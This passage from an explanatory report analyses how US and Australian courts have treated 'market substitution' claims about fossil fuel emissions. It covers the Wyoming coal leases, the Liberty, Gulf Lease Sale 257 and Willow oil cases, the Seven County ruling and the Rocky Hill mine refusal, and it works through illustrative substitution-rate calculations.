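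The demand elasticity is uncertain too. The 2008 forecast also included a case in which the coal price was 29% lower and coal use only 7% higher. That implies an elasticity of about 0.2, which would reduce the savings to about 64, 35 and 18 million tons. The high-cost case is the better guide, because refusing a lease raises the price. Still, a careful agency would have reported a range, which it could have calculated with one division and a table from a source it was already using.

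### What the ruling did not require

The ruling does not require agencies to use any particular method. WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club pointed out that the bureau could have used the National Energy Modeling System, the Energy Information Administration's computer model of the US energy system. Briscoe mentioned the model as evidence that the tools existed, but held that choosing not to use it was lawful. In any case, the groups could not have argued that modelling was compulsory, because they had not raised the point in their comments on the draft study. In *Forecasting Climate Chaos*, a study of the Tenth Circuit's fossil fuel extraction cases, Replogle (2020) concludes that raising a claim at the right stage of permitting is critical to success.

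The ruling also doesn't stop an agency from finding a very high substitution rate. Briscoe repeated the rule that judges cannot overturn a decision merely because some evidence contradicts it. If the bureau had estimated that other mines would replace 95% of the coal and explained how it reached that figure, the court would probably have accepted it, even if the environmental groups had produced a lower one. The bureau lost because it had offered no analysis that the judges could defer to.

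The judges also did not decide whether a better estimate would have changed the bureau's decision. The bureau argued that its error was harmless because it would have issued the leases even if it had found a significant difference in emissions. Briscoe declined to consider this argument because the bureau had not raised it in the district court. The argument may well have been sincere, and NEPA would have allowed the bureau to issue the leases despite such a finding.

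The environmental groups asked the court to cancel the leases. Briscoe refused, partly because their challenge concerned one fairly narrow part of the study, and a lower court might find a more limited remedy. Neither side had addressed what should happen to leases that companies had already bought, and mining was under way on three of the four tracts. The court only ordered the bureau to revise its study.

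### The bureau's second attempt

The Bureau of Land Management published a draft of its new analysis, the *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment*, in July 2018. The bureau repeated its earlier figures for gross emissions but did not calculate how many tons of carbon dioxide refusing the leases would have avoided. It acknowledged that another fuel might replace some of the coal, but kept its old conclusion that "not offering the leases would not significantly affect nationwide greenhouse gas emissions".

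This time the bureau did supply evidence about other mines. It reported that US mines could have produced 1,373 million tons in 2008, when the country consumed 1,121 million, and that Montana alone had about 75 billion tons of recoverable reserves. The two Wyoming mines also had about ten years of coal left, so power companies would have had time to find other suppliers.

The capacity figure includes the two mines, so it makes replacement look easier than it was. They produced 186 million tons in 2008, by the count the bureau used here. Subtracting that leaves the rest of the industry with about 1,187 million tons of capacity, compared with national production of 1,172 million. Nearly every other mine would have had to run at full capacity unless companies opened new ones.

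The bureau's main argument was that demand for coal is inelastic. It cited several studies that found a weak response to price, and explained that a typical coal plant cannot easily burn anything else. But "inelastic" means only that buyers cut their purchases by less than 1% when the price rises by 1%, so demand is also inelastic at the elasticity of 0.4 implied by the 2008 forecast. A lower elasticity could have justified a high substitution rate. With a demand elasticity of 0.1 and a supply elasticity of 2, for example, other mines would replace 95% of the coal, and refusal would avoid about 18 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The bureau could have published an estimate like this and argued that the avoided emissions were too small to matter.

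The draft's own tables also show that coal use responds somewhat to price. They come from the 2010 edition of the *Annual Energy Outlook*, in which coal supplies 43.8% of US electricity in 2035 in the main forecast and 41% if coal costs are high. Total generation is also slightly lower in the high-cost case, so coal plants generate about 7% less power. The bureau described this as a slight effect on the choice of fuel.

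The bureau then looked at what had happened since it issued three of the leases in 2012. US coal production fell from about 1,170 million tons in 2008 to 728 million in 2016. The price of Wyoming coal rose slightly, from $13.56 a ton in 2011 to $14.24 in 2012, and then stayed near $14. The bureau concluded that the leases had not lowered the price or increased coal use.

This comparison has two serious problems. First, the leases were for coal that the mines would need later. Both mines already held about ten years' supply in 2008, so there was little reason to expect the new leases to put extra coal on the market by 2016. Second, cheap shale gas was pushing coal out of power stations during the same years. Coal's share of US electricity fell from about 48% in 2008 to 30% in 2017. The forecast the bureau had used put the 2017 share at about 47%. The leases could have made this decline smaller,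 but the fall in total coal use doesn't show whether they did.

The shale boom also weakens the bureau's claim that power companies cannot easily switch fuels. A coal plant may be unable to burn gas, but a company that owns both kinds of plant can run its gas plants more. The bureau described companies doing this as gas became cheaper.

By 2016 the market had changed in favour of the bureau's conclusion. US mines could then produce about 1,068 million tons a year, 340 million more than they were producing. With so much idle capacity, other mines could probably have increased output at little extra cost, which would raise the substitution rate. This applies most clearly to North Hilight, the only tract the bureau had not yet sold. For that tract, the bureau wrote that emissions "could be similar" with or without a lease, a more cautious claim than the one the Tenth Circuit had rejected.

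The bureau again chose not to run the National Energy Modeling System. It explained that the model usually needs two or three specialists for each of its many parts and works at too large a scale for a single lease. The model also does not separate federal coal from state and private coal, so it could not show private mines replacing the coal the government withheld. These are reasonable objections to that model, but they do not explain why the bureau made no simpler estimate.

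The bureau gave the public until 4 October 2018 to comment on the draft, according to *BLM announces 30-day extension of comment period for Wright Area Coal Leasing* (2018). WildEarth Guardians called the new conclusion bizarre and reported that more than 5,000 people had answered its appeal for objections. The bureau noted that many of the messages seemed to come from a form letter. In *BLM Wyoming finalizes environmental assessment on Wright Area coal leasing decisions*, it said that the final assessment resolves the problems the court identified and "augments" the bureau's earlier decision. Companies were still mining the three tracts they had leased.

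## What happened when US agencies replaced the assumption with a model?

The Bureau of Land Management never modelled the coal market for its Wyoming leases. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the federal agency that leases the seabed off the US coast to drilling companies, did have a model for oil. It used a program called MarketSim to estimate how energy markets would react if it withheld an area. This looks like the analysis that the Tenth Circuit had found missing in 2017. The ocean bureau concluded in its studies that drilling would not raise global emissions, and even that refusing to allow drilling would raise them. Between 2020 and 2022, three courts rejected studies based on the model for the same omission.

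### Liberty, where refusal appeared to raise emissions

Hilcorp Alaska wanted to build a gravel island in the Beaufort Sea, off Alaska's north coast, and drill for oil from it. It expected the project, called Liberty, to produce about 120 million barrels over 15 to 20 years. The ocean bureau estimated that total emissions would be 64.57 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if Hilcorp drilled and 89.94 million if it didn't, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the project, *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020). The bureau attributed the difference to replacement oil coming from places with weaker environmental rules and travelling further.

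Environmental groups objected that the bureau had calculated the two totals in different ways. For drilling, it added up the emissions from producing and burning Liberty's oil. For the no-action alternative, it used MarketSim to estimate the emissions from whatever energy would replace that oil. Judge Paez, who wrote the opinion, saw nothing wrong with this. The difference would have been the same 25.37 million tonnes if the bureau had subtracted the replacement emissions from Liberty's own and compared the result with zero.

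The groups succeeded with their other objection, that the bureau had counted changes in American consumption but treated foreign consumption as fixed. Withholding Liberty's oil would raise the world price slightly, so buyers in other countries would use less.

### How the omission changes the answer

The bureau gives MarketSim a forecast of how much oil and gas an area would produce at a low, middle or high price. The model estimates which energy sources would replace that production if the bureau withheld it, and the bureau then converts the result into emissions. Paez lists some of the model's assumptions: demand for oil and gas stays almost constant for the next 40 to 70 years, Americans use all the oil and gas the country produces, and foreign suppliers can provide replacement oil without restriction. The last assumption is close to one of the conditions for perfect substitution.

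An agency that also leaves out foreign buyers can miss most of the drop in oil use. Suppose the government withholds 100 barrels and other producers replace 57 of them, as Prest and colleagues estimate. The world then burns 43 fewer barrels. If Americans use a fifth of the world's oil and all buyers react to price alike, Americans account for about 9 of those barrels and foreigners for the other 34.

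The United States now imports 91 barrels to replace the 100 it lost. Of these, 57 are newly pumped, and foreigners would have burned the other 34 if the price had not risen. An agency that counts all 91 as replacement and ignores the reduction abroad gets a substitution rate of 91% instead of the true 57%. This table shows how refusal affects emissions, with one unit equal to the emissions from one barrel.

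| Emissions of replacement oil | All consumption counted | Foreign consumption left out |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the withheld oil | 43 avoided | 9 avoided |
| 10% higher | 37 avoided | about 0 |
| 20% higher | 32 avoided | 9 added |

By leaving out effects outside the country, an agency can get roughly the same answer as if it had assumed perfect substitution, even when its model includes buyers who respond to price.

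Leaving out foreign buyers explains only part of the Liberty result. The bureau's figure for drilling is about 540 kilograms a barrel, close to the world average of 520 in the data that Prest and colleagues used. Its figure for refusal is about 750 kilograms for every barrel left in the ground. The omission can raise the apparent substitution rate to 100% at most, and even at that rate the replacement energy would have to be nearly 40% dirtier than Liberty's oil to produce the bureau's figure. Even oil sands crude is not that dirty. Paez did not make this calculation but complained that nothing in the record justified the bureau's assumption about dirtier foreign oil.

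At a substitution rate of 57%, refusing Liberty would reduce world oil consumption by about 52 million barrels. If nearly all of that reduction were abroad, including it in the bureau's calculation would lower the emissions total for refusal by about 27 million tonnes, making it about equal to the total for approval. If the replacement oil were also no dirtier than Liberty's, refusal would avoid roughly 28 million tonnes of emissions.

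### Why the judges did not accept the bureau's reasons

The bureau defended the omission in two pages of a 600-page study, arguing that Liberty was such a small part of the world market that its effect on prices, and therefore on foreign consumption, would be negligible. But under the formula e / (e + d), the substitution rate does not depend on the project's size. Paez did not go through the algebra, but wrote that the bureau could not ignore basic economics and declare the effect negligible without citing any evidence.

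The bureau also argued that it did not know which countries would use less oil, or how much carbon dioxide their fuels would emit. But the groups had submitted studies showing that a rough estimate was possible. In one, the Stockholm Environment Institute had made what it called a "simple calculation" from numbers the bureau had published. The bureau dismissed these studies as simplistic, and Paez replied that MarketSim's assumptions looked no less simplistic.

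The ruling required the bureau to estimate the emissions from foreign consumption or explain thoroughly why it couldn't. Paez refused to defer to the bureau's judgment because its expertise was in managing offshore energy, not the economics of greenhouse gases. The court cancelled the approval of Liberty, partly because of how the bureau had handled foreign emissions and partly because of faults in a separate study of the effects on polar bears.

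### The Gulf of Mexico lease sale

The next case showed that the ocean bureau had already estimated the missing quantity, the drop in foreign oil use. In November 2021 the bureau held Lease Sale 257, which offered 80.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico and was the largest offshore sale in US history. The bureau took the sale's emissions figures from a 2016 report on its leasing program for 2017 to 2022. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Friends of the Earth v. Haaland* (2022), MarketSim had estimated that without the program foreigners would use about 1, 4 or 6 billion fewer barrels of oil, depending on its price. The report's next sentence left this reduction out of the emissions total.

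The Ninth Circuit had mistakenly attributed the same three figures to Liberty alone, since a field with 120 million barrels could not change foreign consumption by billions of barrels. Burning a barrel releases about 390 kilograms of greenhouse gas, according to data from Prest and colleagues, so for the whole program, the excluded reductions in foreign consumption would avoid roughly 0.4, 1.6 and 2.3 billion tonnes of emissions. The bureau had found that emissions would be only "slightly higher" without the lease sales, and the judge thought that including foreign consumption would probably reverse this finding.

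After losing the Liberty case, the bureau wrote an addendum defending its method. It claimed that it could not obtain the necessary data "at any cost" in the near term. It also pointed out that the program would raise world oil consumption by 3.9 billion barrels, against a total of 2.8 trillion. That is only 0.14%, but the bureau had described the emissions of the two futures it was comparing as nearly equal, so even a small share of world consumption could easily determine which was higher.

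The bureau contradicted its claim about data a few weeks after it gave the sale final approval. In a draft study for the next sale, Lease Sale 258, it estimated foreign emissions by applying a single emissions factor to all the oil burned, largely following the Stockholm institute. The bureau acknowledged in the draft that it had gained no new data or capabilities since the Liberty ruling.

Unlike the Ninth Circuit, the judge accepted that the bureau had real experience with energy markets and gave its use of MarketSim "substantial deference". The bureau still lost because it had calculated an important effect and then dropped it without a good reason. The judge also accepted that agencies can leave out truly speculative effects. In an earlier case, for example, the Department of Energy did not have to estimate how far exported gas would compete with renewable energy. MarketSim also did not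 calculate changes in foreign demand for natural gas, but the groups had not challenged that omission.

The sale had brought in $191 million, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, but the bureau had not yet awarded the leases when the court cancelled the sale on 27 January 2022. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, appealed within two weeks, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, Congress ordered the government to reinstate the sale, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in a later ruling, *Healthy Gulf v. Haaland*. So even when a court requires a better emissions estimate under NEPA, Congress can approve the leases without one.

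### Willow

The Bureau of Land Management used the ocean bureau's method for Willow, a ConocoPhillips oil project on federal land in northern Alaska. It approved the project in October 2020, shortly before the Liberty ruling. In August 2021 the federal district court in Alaska cancelled the approval, partly because the analysis, like the one for Liberty, left out foreign consumption. According to the judge in the Gulf case, the land bureau explained the omission at greater length than the ocean bureau had for Liberty, but did not identify the research it relied on or respond to the studies that had calculated the effect.

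The bureau then wrote a supplementary study to correct the faults the court had found. In March 2023 it approved a smaller version of Willow, with three drill sites instead of the five ConocoPhillips had proposed. The company gave up about 68,000 acres of leases as a result. Environmental groups sued within days.

The plaintiffs' complaint about emissions was now different. *Sovereign Iñupiat for a Living Arctic v. Bureau of Land Management* (U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, 2023) describes it as a claim that the bureau had not properly analysed emissions from *future* oil fields nearby, which Willow's roads, pipelines and processing plant would make easier to develop. The dispute was about how much oil to attribute to the project. An agency applies the substitution rate only after that, to work out how much of the oil other producers would have supplied.

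Judge Gleason, who had cancelled the first approval, dismissed the new cases in November 2023. Courthouse News reports that she found the bureau had corrected its earlier mistakes. The groups appealed, and in June 2025 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to largely uphold the approval. Bloomberg Law's *Pared Down Willow Project Approval Needs Further Explanation* (2025) reports that the judges found the study of greenhouse gases adequate.

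The judges did find one error, unrelated to market substitution. When choosing which versions of Willow to study, the bureau had required what it called full field development. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that this standard ruled out any version that would leave behind an amount of oil worth extracting. The bureau then approved a version that did not fully meet the standard. The Ninth Circuit held in *Ctr. for Biological Diversity v. Bureau of Land Mgmt* (2025) that the bureau had not given reasons for the change. Farah (2025) reports in *9th Circuit allows Willow project to proceed but gives the agency homework* that Judge Ryan Nelson described the error as "procedural, not a substantive violation". The court ordered the bureau to explain the change but left the approval in force.

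### The Supreme Court limits NEPA review

Two weeks before the Willow ruling, on 29 May 2025, the US Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway connecting the Uinta Basin, an isolated oil-producing area, to the national network. Trains would carry mostly waxy crude oil to Gulf Coast refineries. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved the line in 2021 after writing a 637-page impact statement.

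Opponents argued that the board should have considered the effects of extra drilling in the basin and of refining the oil more than 1,000 miles away. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that the board should have analysed the refineries' emissions because it could prevent them by refusing to approve the railway. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains the two grounds for the ruling.

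One ground was that judges should defer to an agency's choice of how far to follow a project's indirect effects, if that choice falls within a broad range of reasonable ones. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion, criticised lower courts for intrusive reviews that had delayed projects and made impact statements longer.

The other ground was that NEPA does not require an agency to study separate projects, even if it can foresee them and they would not happen without its approval. The board did not regulate oil wells or refineries. Other companies would decide whether to build them, and other agencies whether to permit them. These decisions break the chain of proximate cause, the legal limit on how far responsibility extends along a series of consequences.

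The three liberal justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The law governing railways does not let the board refuse a line because of the product its trains would carry. Since the board could not act on the emissions from oil, it did not have to study them. The majority made the same point in a footnote but did not limit its ruling to agencies that lack the power to act.

The same board lost the *Mid States* coal railway case in 2003 but would very probably win it today. The Liberty ruling is weaker too, because Paez relied on *Mid States* for the principle that an agency must address an effect whose general nature is foreseeable, even if its size is not.

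Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the decision may have clarified the standards of review, modified them or created new ones. Perkins Coie thinks it made little new law.

### Agencies that decline to count combustion

An agency can now avoid the argument about market substitution by not estimating emissions from burning the fuel. Whether that is lawful probably depends on what the agency regulates. A railway board has the strongest case for omitting the estimate, since it has no power over oil or refineries. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses gas pipelines, also has a strong case because it does not regulate power stations. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* concludes that the ruling severely limits climate analysis for pipelines and similar infrastructure, where most of the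 harm occurs before or after the fuel passes through.

The law is less clear for agencies that lease coal and oil. They control whether a company may extract the fuel, and the Gulf ruling found that the ocean bureau could have cancelled the lease sale on environmental grounds. It is also hard to describe millions of people driving cars as a "separate project". But a leasing agency can cite the Supreme Court's instruction that courts defer to agencies on how far to trace indirect effects. The Willow appeal did not test this argument, because the agency in that case had chosen to estimate the emissions. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have Substantial Discretion* identifies another open question, which is how far agencies may study such effects if they want to.

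### Agencies that rely on substitution

If an agency does claim that other suppliers would replace the fuel, it is making a factual claim that a court can check. Judges still ask whether a decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, so an agency that repeated the Wyoming coal assumption, with no evidence and against its own forecast, could lose.

The Gulf ruling probably has a better chance of surviving than the Liberty ruling. The Gulf judge had already given the ocean bureau "substantial deference," the phrase the Supreme Court later used, and could fault the bureau for ignoring a number it had calculated without second-guessing its expertise. Paez's refusal to defer on economics in the Liberty ruling is much harder to defend now.

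Both rulings also rely on the rule that an agency must either estimate emissions or explain why it can't. That rule comes from *Sabal Trail*, a 2017 decision in which the D.C. Circuit told FERC to consider emissions from power stations supplied by a new pipeline. In September 2025 the same court declared that the Supreme Court had overridden *Sabal Trail*, which weakens both rulings. A weak substitution analysis may now be riskier for an agency than no analysis, because opponents can look for contradictions in a published estimate but have no estimate to test if the agency lawfully leaves out emissions from combustion.

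Challengers who win in court are also less likely to stop a project now. The Supreme Court wrote that judges need not cancel an approval because of a flawed impact statement unless they have reason to believe the agency might refuse the project once the flaw was fixed. An agency can now cite that opinion to argue that its error was harmless, if it raises the argument in time, which the Bureau of Land Management failed to do in the Wyoming case.

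### When another company would build the pipeline

In *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2025), the D.C. Circuit declared *Sabal Trail* overridden and also accepted an argument much like market substitution. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, planned to replace a coal-fired unit with a gas turbine, and FERC approved a 32-mile pipeline to supply the turbine. FERC credited the pipeline with a net reduction in emissions because gas emits less than the coal it would replace.

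But in its no-action alternative, FERC assumed that if it refused this pipeline, somebody would build another and the switch from coal to gas would go ahead anyway. The Sierra Club argued that the pipeline could not cause a reduction in emissions that would happen without it. Suppose the switch cuts emissions from 100 tons to 50. If another pipeline would replace this one, emissions are 50 tons with or without FERC's approval, so approving it has no net effect. FERC can get a reduction of 50 tons only by comparing approval with a future in which the coal unit keeps running.

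Judge Walker, writing for the court, saw no contradiction. The no-action alternative gives a baseline for comparing options, while the study of effects covers what the pipeline would cause if FERC approved it. Walker reasoned that either of two pipelines could bring about the same reduction, and each would still count as a legal cause of it. The Sierra Club had also weakened its own case, because it wanted FERC to attribute the gas plant's emissions to the pipeline but not the reduction from closing the coal unit.

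FERC's approach is hard to defend as an estimate of net emissions, but the legal reasoning could help opponents of fossil fuel projects. If a pipeline can count as causing a reduction in emissions even if another pipeline would have replaced it, a new mine should count as causing emissions even if another mine would have replaced it. The ruling allows agencies to reason this way but does not require it. FERC also had better evidence than the coal bureau did in 2017, since the power company had written that it would need to keep running its coal units unless it had a new source of electricity.

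The same district court had accepted this kind of replacement in *Oceana*, a 2014 case that the Gulf ruling discusses. The court let the ocean bureau assume that if the bureau cancelled one lease sale, it would eventually hold another in the same area. An agency may find it easier to justify a prediction about a particular area or power plant than one about every supplier in a world market.

A majority of two judges treated *Sabal Trail* as overridden by the Supreme Court's decision and announced that "the era of searching NEPA review is over". Judge Pillard declined to join those passages. National Law Review's *The D.C. Circuit Recognizes Seven County’s Abrogation of Sabal Trail* (2025) describes the ruling as the court's first acknowledgement that its 2017 decision no longer held.

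In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit upheld a FERC order that limited the agency's jurisdiction to part of a planned pipeline, which showed how a developer might narrow a review. American Legal Blogger (2025) advises companies that they can improve their chances of a limited NEPA review by seeking approval for only part of a project when the rest may fall outside FERC's jurisdiction.

### Changes to the NEPA rules

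The Council on Environmental Quality, which coordinates NEPA across federal agencies, also rescinded its regulations in February 2025, including those the earlier rulings relied on. One rule applied when an agency lacked information about a foreseeable and significant harm. The agency had to state what was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible evidence, and assess the harm by generally accepted methods. The courts in the Liberty and Gulf cases both used this rule against the ocean bureau's claim that it lacked data on foreign consumption.

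The old rules still apply to some decisions that agencies made under them, as the parties agreed in the Tennessee pipeline case. Agencies are writing their own procedures for new decisions, and Perkins Coie expects this to produce a wider range of views about what NEPA requires. Each agency could keep or drop the rule on missing information.

NEPA itself now requires a no-action alternative, so the requirement does not depend on those regulations. An agency that includes emissions from burning the fuel when it compares the project with no action still has to decide how much of the fuel other suppliers would replace.

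## Why did the Rocky Hill judgment reject the claim?

In February 2019 Brian Preston, the chief judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, refused permission for a coal mine at Rocky Hill, near the town of Gloucester, after a merits review. The company had claimed that other suppliers would replace its coal. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Preston found that the company had not proved this. He also wrote that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable just because somebody else might cause it instead.

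### The mine and the grounds for refusing it

Gloucester Resources planned to dig 21 million tonnes of coal from three open pits over 16 years. It would mainly sell coking coal, which is used to make steel. In its assessment, the company estimated that running the mine, including its electricity use, would emit about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that customers burning the coal would emit at least 36 million tonnes. The total, excluding shipping, is at least 37.8 million tonnes, or about nine hours of the world's carbon dioxide emissions at the time.

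The state's planning commission had rejected the mine in December 2017 because it conflicted with the land's zoning, would spoil the view and was not in the public interest. Climate change was not among its reasons. The company appealed five days later. Groundswell Gloucester, a residents' group, then got permission to join the case and argued that the mine's emissions were a reason to refuse it.

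Preston found that the planning, visual and social harms justified refusal by themselves. Some homes stood about a kilometre from the planned pit. To hide the pits, the company would have built an earth barrier about 2.5 kilometres long and up to 40 metres high, in a valley known for its scenery. About 90% of the 2,570 public submissions opposed the mine. The emissions added "a further reason for refusal", so the company would have lost even if Preston had accepted its market substitution argument in full.

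Floro and Brown (2019), two members of the residents' legal team, note in their commentary *Wrong place, wrong time* that law firms and the media had emphasised the climate reasoning. Floro and Brown themselves call the judgment "far from radical" and in some respects a conventional planning decision, although they also say it was the first time an Australian court had refused a coal mine because of its effect on the climate. The company gave notice in March 2019 that it might appeal but dropped the idea in May, so no higher court reviewed Preston's reasoning.

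### The experts

The residents' group called Will Steffen, a climate scientist, who relied on a carbon budget, an estimate of how much more carbon people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, Steffen put the remaining budget at 215 billion tonnes of carbon, or a little over 21 years of emissions at the current rate. Mines and wells already operating or approved would use up more than that, so he concluded that governments should approve no new ones.

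Brian Fisher, an economist who testified for the company, replied that countries could stay within the budget in many ways and that blocking this mine was an expensive one. He estimated blocking it would cost roughly a hundred times as much as the emission cuts the Australian government was already getting through its Emissions Reduction Fund. He also argued that steelmakers had few substitutes for coking coal, so they would buy it elsewhere.

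The two experts on coal demand agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for coking coal, including demand for coal with the same properties as Rocky Hill's, but they disagreed about how demand would change. Manley, a geologist at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie who appeared for the company, expected the seaborne trade in coking coal to grow from 300 million tonnes a year to 370 million by 2035, mainly because of India. Tim Buckley, an energy finance analyst who appeared for the residents, cited an International Energy Agency scenario in which world demand for coking coal falls by 39% between 2016 and 2040. The scenario assumes that governments do enough to have an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C, and Manley doubted that they would.

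### No proof that other mines would replace the coal

Preston first addressed carbon leakage. Fisher had argued that Australian mines met some of the highest environmental standards in the world, so emissions could rise if mining moved abroad. Preston replied that the company had not shown that mining would move. If other Australian mines supplied the coal, buyers would get coal of similar quality, mined to the same standards. He noted that a Dutch appeal court in the *Urgenda* case had rejected a similar claim for lack of proof. In the earlier formula for net emissions, replacement coal from a similar mine makes r about 1. Refusing Rocky Hill might then not reduce emissions, but it would not raise them.

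Fisher had predicted that if Australia did not meet the demand, companies would develop mines "in countries such as India and Indonesia". Preston did not think this was certain. He cited Indian policies as evidence against it: a tax on all coal, pollution controls, more renewable energy and new power lines to carry it. Most of these are weak evidence about Rocky Hill, because they would reduce the coal that India burns for electricity, and Rocky Hill would have sold mainly to steelworks. Only the tax clearly covered the coking coal that steelworks use.

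Preston then suggested that refusal might set an example. Under international climate agreements, developed countries are supposed to lead in cutting emissions, and developing countries have made commitments too. If Australia refused a mine partly on climate grounds, India or Indonesia might do the same. Preston cited no evidence that either government would pay attention to a decision about one fairly small Australian mine. He didn't strictly need any, because he only had to show that new mines might not replace Rocky Hill. But an outcome can be very likely without being certain, and planning authorities routinely have to act on likelihoods.

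Preston also had no evidence about how demand, the other coal available and differences in price would affect whether a foreign mine could replace Rocky Hill's coal. Without that evidence, he wrote, "no assumption can be made" that new foreign mines would replace the lost coal. He supported this with the Tenth Circuit's ruling on the Wyoming leases.

The Tenth Circuit's ruling fits this part of the judgment well, but that court sent the question back to an agency. Preston was making the decision himself, so he needed some view of what refusal would achieve. The company had not proved that other suppliers would completely replace the mine's coal, which left the substitution rate unknown. Preston did not estimate it, and he weighed the climate harm using the mine's gross emissions, as if the rate were zero.

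The coal industry also answered his point about foreign governments. In World Coal's *Coal Council of Australia criticises court's declining of Rocky Hill application*, the council argued that the ruling would benefit producers with spare capacity, including some in the United States, Canada, Russia and Mongolia. A mine that is already open can often produce more without a new approval, so it doesn't matter much whether India follows Australia's example.

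The same argument can fare better in judicial review. *The Living Wonders case* (Peel, 2024) reports that in 2023 the Federal Court of Australia found no legal error in a minister's reasoning that two mines would cause no net increase in emissions.

### If other mines can meet demand, what does refusal save?

Two of Preston's findings are hard to reconcile. He named 13 Australian mines that could supply coking coal with high fluidity, a property that helps different coals bind together when steelmakers turn them into coke. He concluded that Australian mines could meet demand without Rocky Hill. He used this finding against both the leakage argument and the company's claim that the world needed the mine's coal for steel. Yet he also found that refusing the mine would prevent "a meaningful amount of GHG emissions". If the other mines dug an extra tonne for every tonne Rocky Hill would have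 produced, refusal would prevent hardly any.

In Preston's defence, other mines can meet demand without increasing their output to replace Rocky Hill's coal. Suppose the existing mines plan to produce 100 tonnes, and steelworks want to buy 100 at today's price. If Preston refuses Rocky Hill, the steelworks can still buy all the coal they want, and no other mine has to expand.

Now suppose Rocky Hill opens and adds 5 tonnes. If steelworks buy exactly 100 tonnes whatever the price, other mines cut their output by 5, and total emissions are the same as if Preston had refused the mine. Opening the mine raises emissions only if the extra coal lowers the price and buyers use more. If other mines cut back by 4 tonnes and buyers use 1 tonne more, refusing Rocky Hill prevents the emissions from 1 tonne. Preston's findings are therefore consistent, but they don't show how much refusal would reduce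 emissions. That depends on how buyers and other mines respond to price, and he had no figures for either.

The evidence Preston did have points to a fairly high substitution rate. About 74% of the world's steel came from a process that depends on coking coal, and Preston accepted that steelmakers would probably still want coking coal throughout the mine's life. This suggests buyers would not cut back much if the price rose. Buckley's evidence that other mines had ample capacity suggests they could easily produce more. Buckley used this evidence to show that the world did not need Rocky Hill, but that capacity would also make it easier to replace the mine's coal.

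If other mines replaced 80% of the coal with similar coal, refusal would avoid about 7.6 million tonnes of emissions over the mine's life, instead of 37.8 million. At a rate of 95%, it would avoid about 1.9 million. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much Preston's use of "meaningful" depends on the replacement rate, which nobody gave him.

Economists have a general reason to expect that blocking a mine would save at least some emissions. The Conversation's *Why the drug dealer's defence doesn't work for exporting coal* includes a chart of production costs at coking coal mines. Most Australian mines are at the low-cost end, so a more expensive supplier would probably replace one that stayed shut. This argument is good for Australian coal as a whole but weaker for a single mine, because other Australian mines with similar costs might replace it. The saving would probably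 not be zero, but a judge couldn't use the general argument to work out whether it would be 2% of the mine's emissions or 40%.

### The "logical flaw"

Preston's other answer would apply even if other mines replaced all of the coal. He wrote that the market substitution argument contained a logical flaw: "The environmental impact remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused." The chance that another mine would do the same harm was therefore no reason to approve this one. Critics often call the argument the "drug dealer's defence", after the dealer who says that customers would only buy from someone else.

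No judge would acquit a street dealer on the ground that others would step in, even if the dealer was right. The article in The Conversation concedes that the dealer may well be right. The work takes little skill and pays better than the minimum wage, so when the police arrest one dealer, another soon takes over.

Whether a coal mine is in the same position depends on *why* its emissions are unacceptable. Suppose they are unacceptable because they would make the world warmer. If another mine would certainly have emitted the same amount, approving Rocky Hill would not add to the warming. The company would then be denying that approval adds to the harm, rather than excusing an unacceptable harm. Calling the emissions unacceptable before considering replacement assumes the point in dispute.

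The reason might instead be that a public authority should not approve a project that does serious damage, even if another supplier is ready to replace it. Many people find this convincing, but it is a moral view, and the company could reject it without making a logical error.

Preston's wording leaves unclear which of these he meant. The phrase "regardless of where it is caused" suggests that he would have refused the mine even if replacement were certain. But he also contrasted a "definite" mine with a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative, and an uncertain replacement is a weak justification on either view. Because the company had not proved its claim, he did not have to decide whether proof would have changed the outcome.

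The main grounds for refusal did not depend on whether other mines would replace the coal. If a mine in another valley supplied the coal, the climate would be no better off, but Gloucester would keep its scenery and quiet, because nobody else was waiting to mine the same valley.

### When refusal is costly and achieves nothing

The objection to Preston's view is clearest if other suppliers would certainly replace all of Rocky Hill's coal. Refusing the mine would then prevent no warming, but the district would lose a mine that planned to employ 110 people, and the state would lose royalties. Fisher's cost estimate illustrates the same problem. If it treated all the mine's emissions as avoided, a substitution rate of 95% would make each tonne actually avoided 20 times as expensive as estimated. At 100%, refusal would not reduce emissions at all.

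Preston replied to Fisher that a planning authority decides the application in front of it and does not design the cheapest way for the world to cut emissions. That explains why he did not have to approve the mine just because someone could make cheaper cuts elsewhere, but not why anyone should bear the cost of a refusal that doesn't reduce emissions.

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a paper first published in English in 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover observes that most people would be reluctant to take this excuse seriously, since a hired killer or a police torturer could also use it. But he thinks it is very hard to refute, especially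 for people who judge actions by their consequences.

Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every plate and claims that nobody could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

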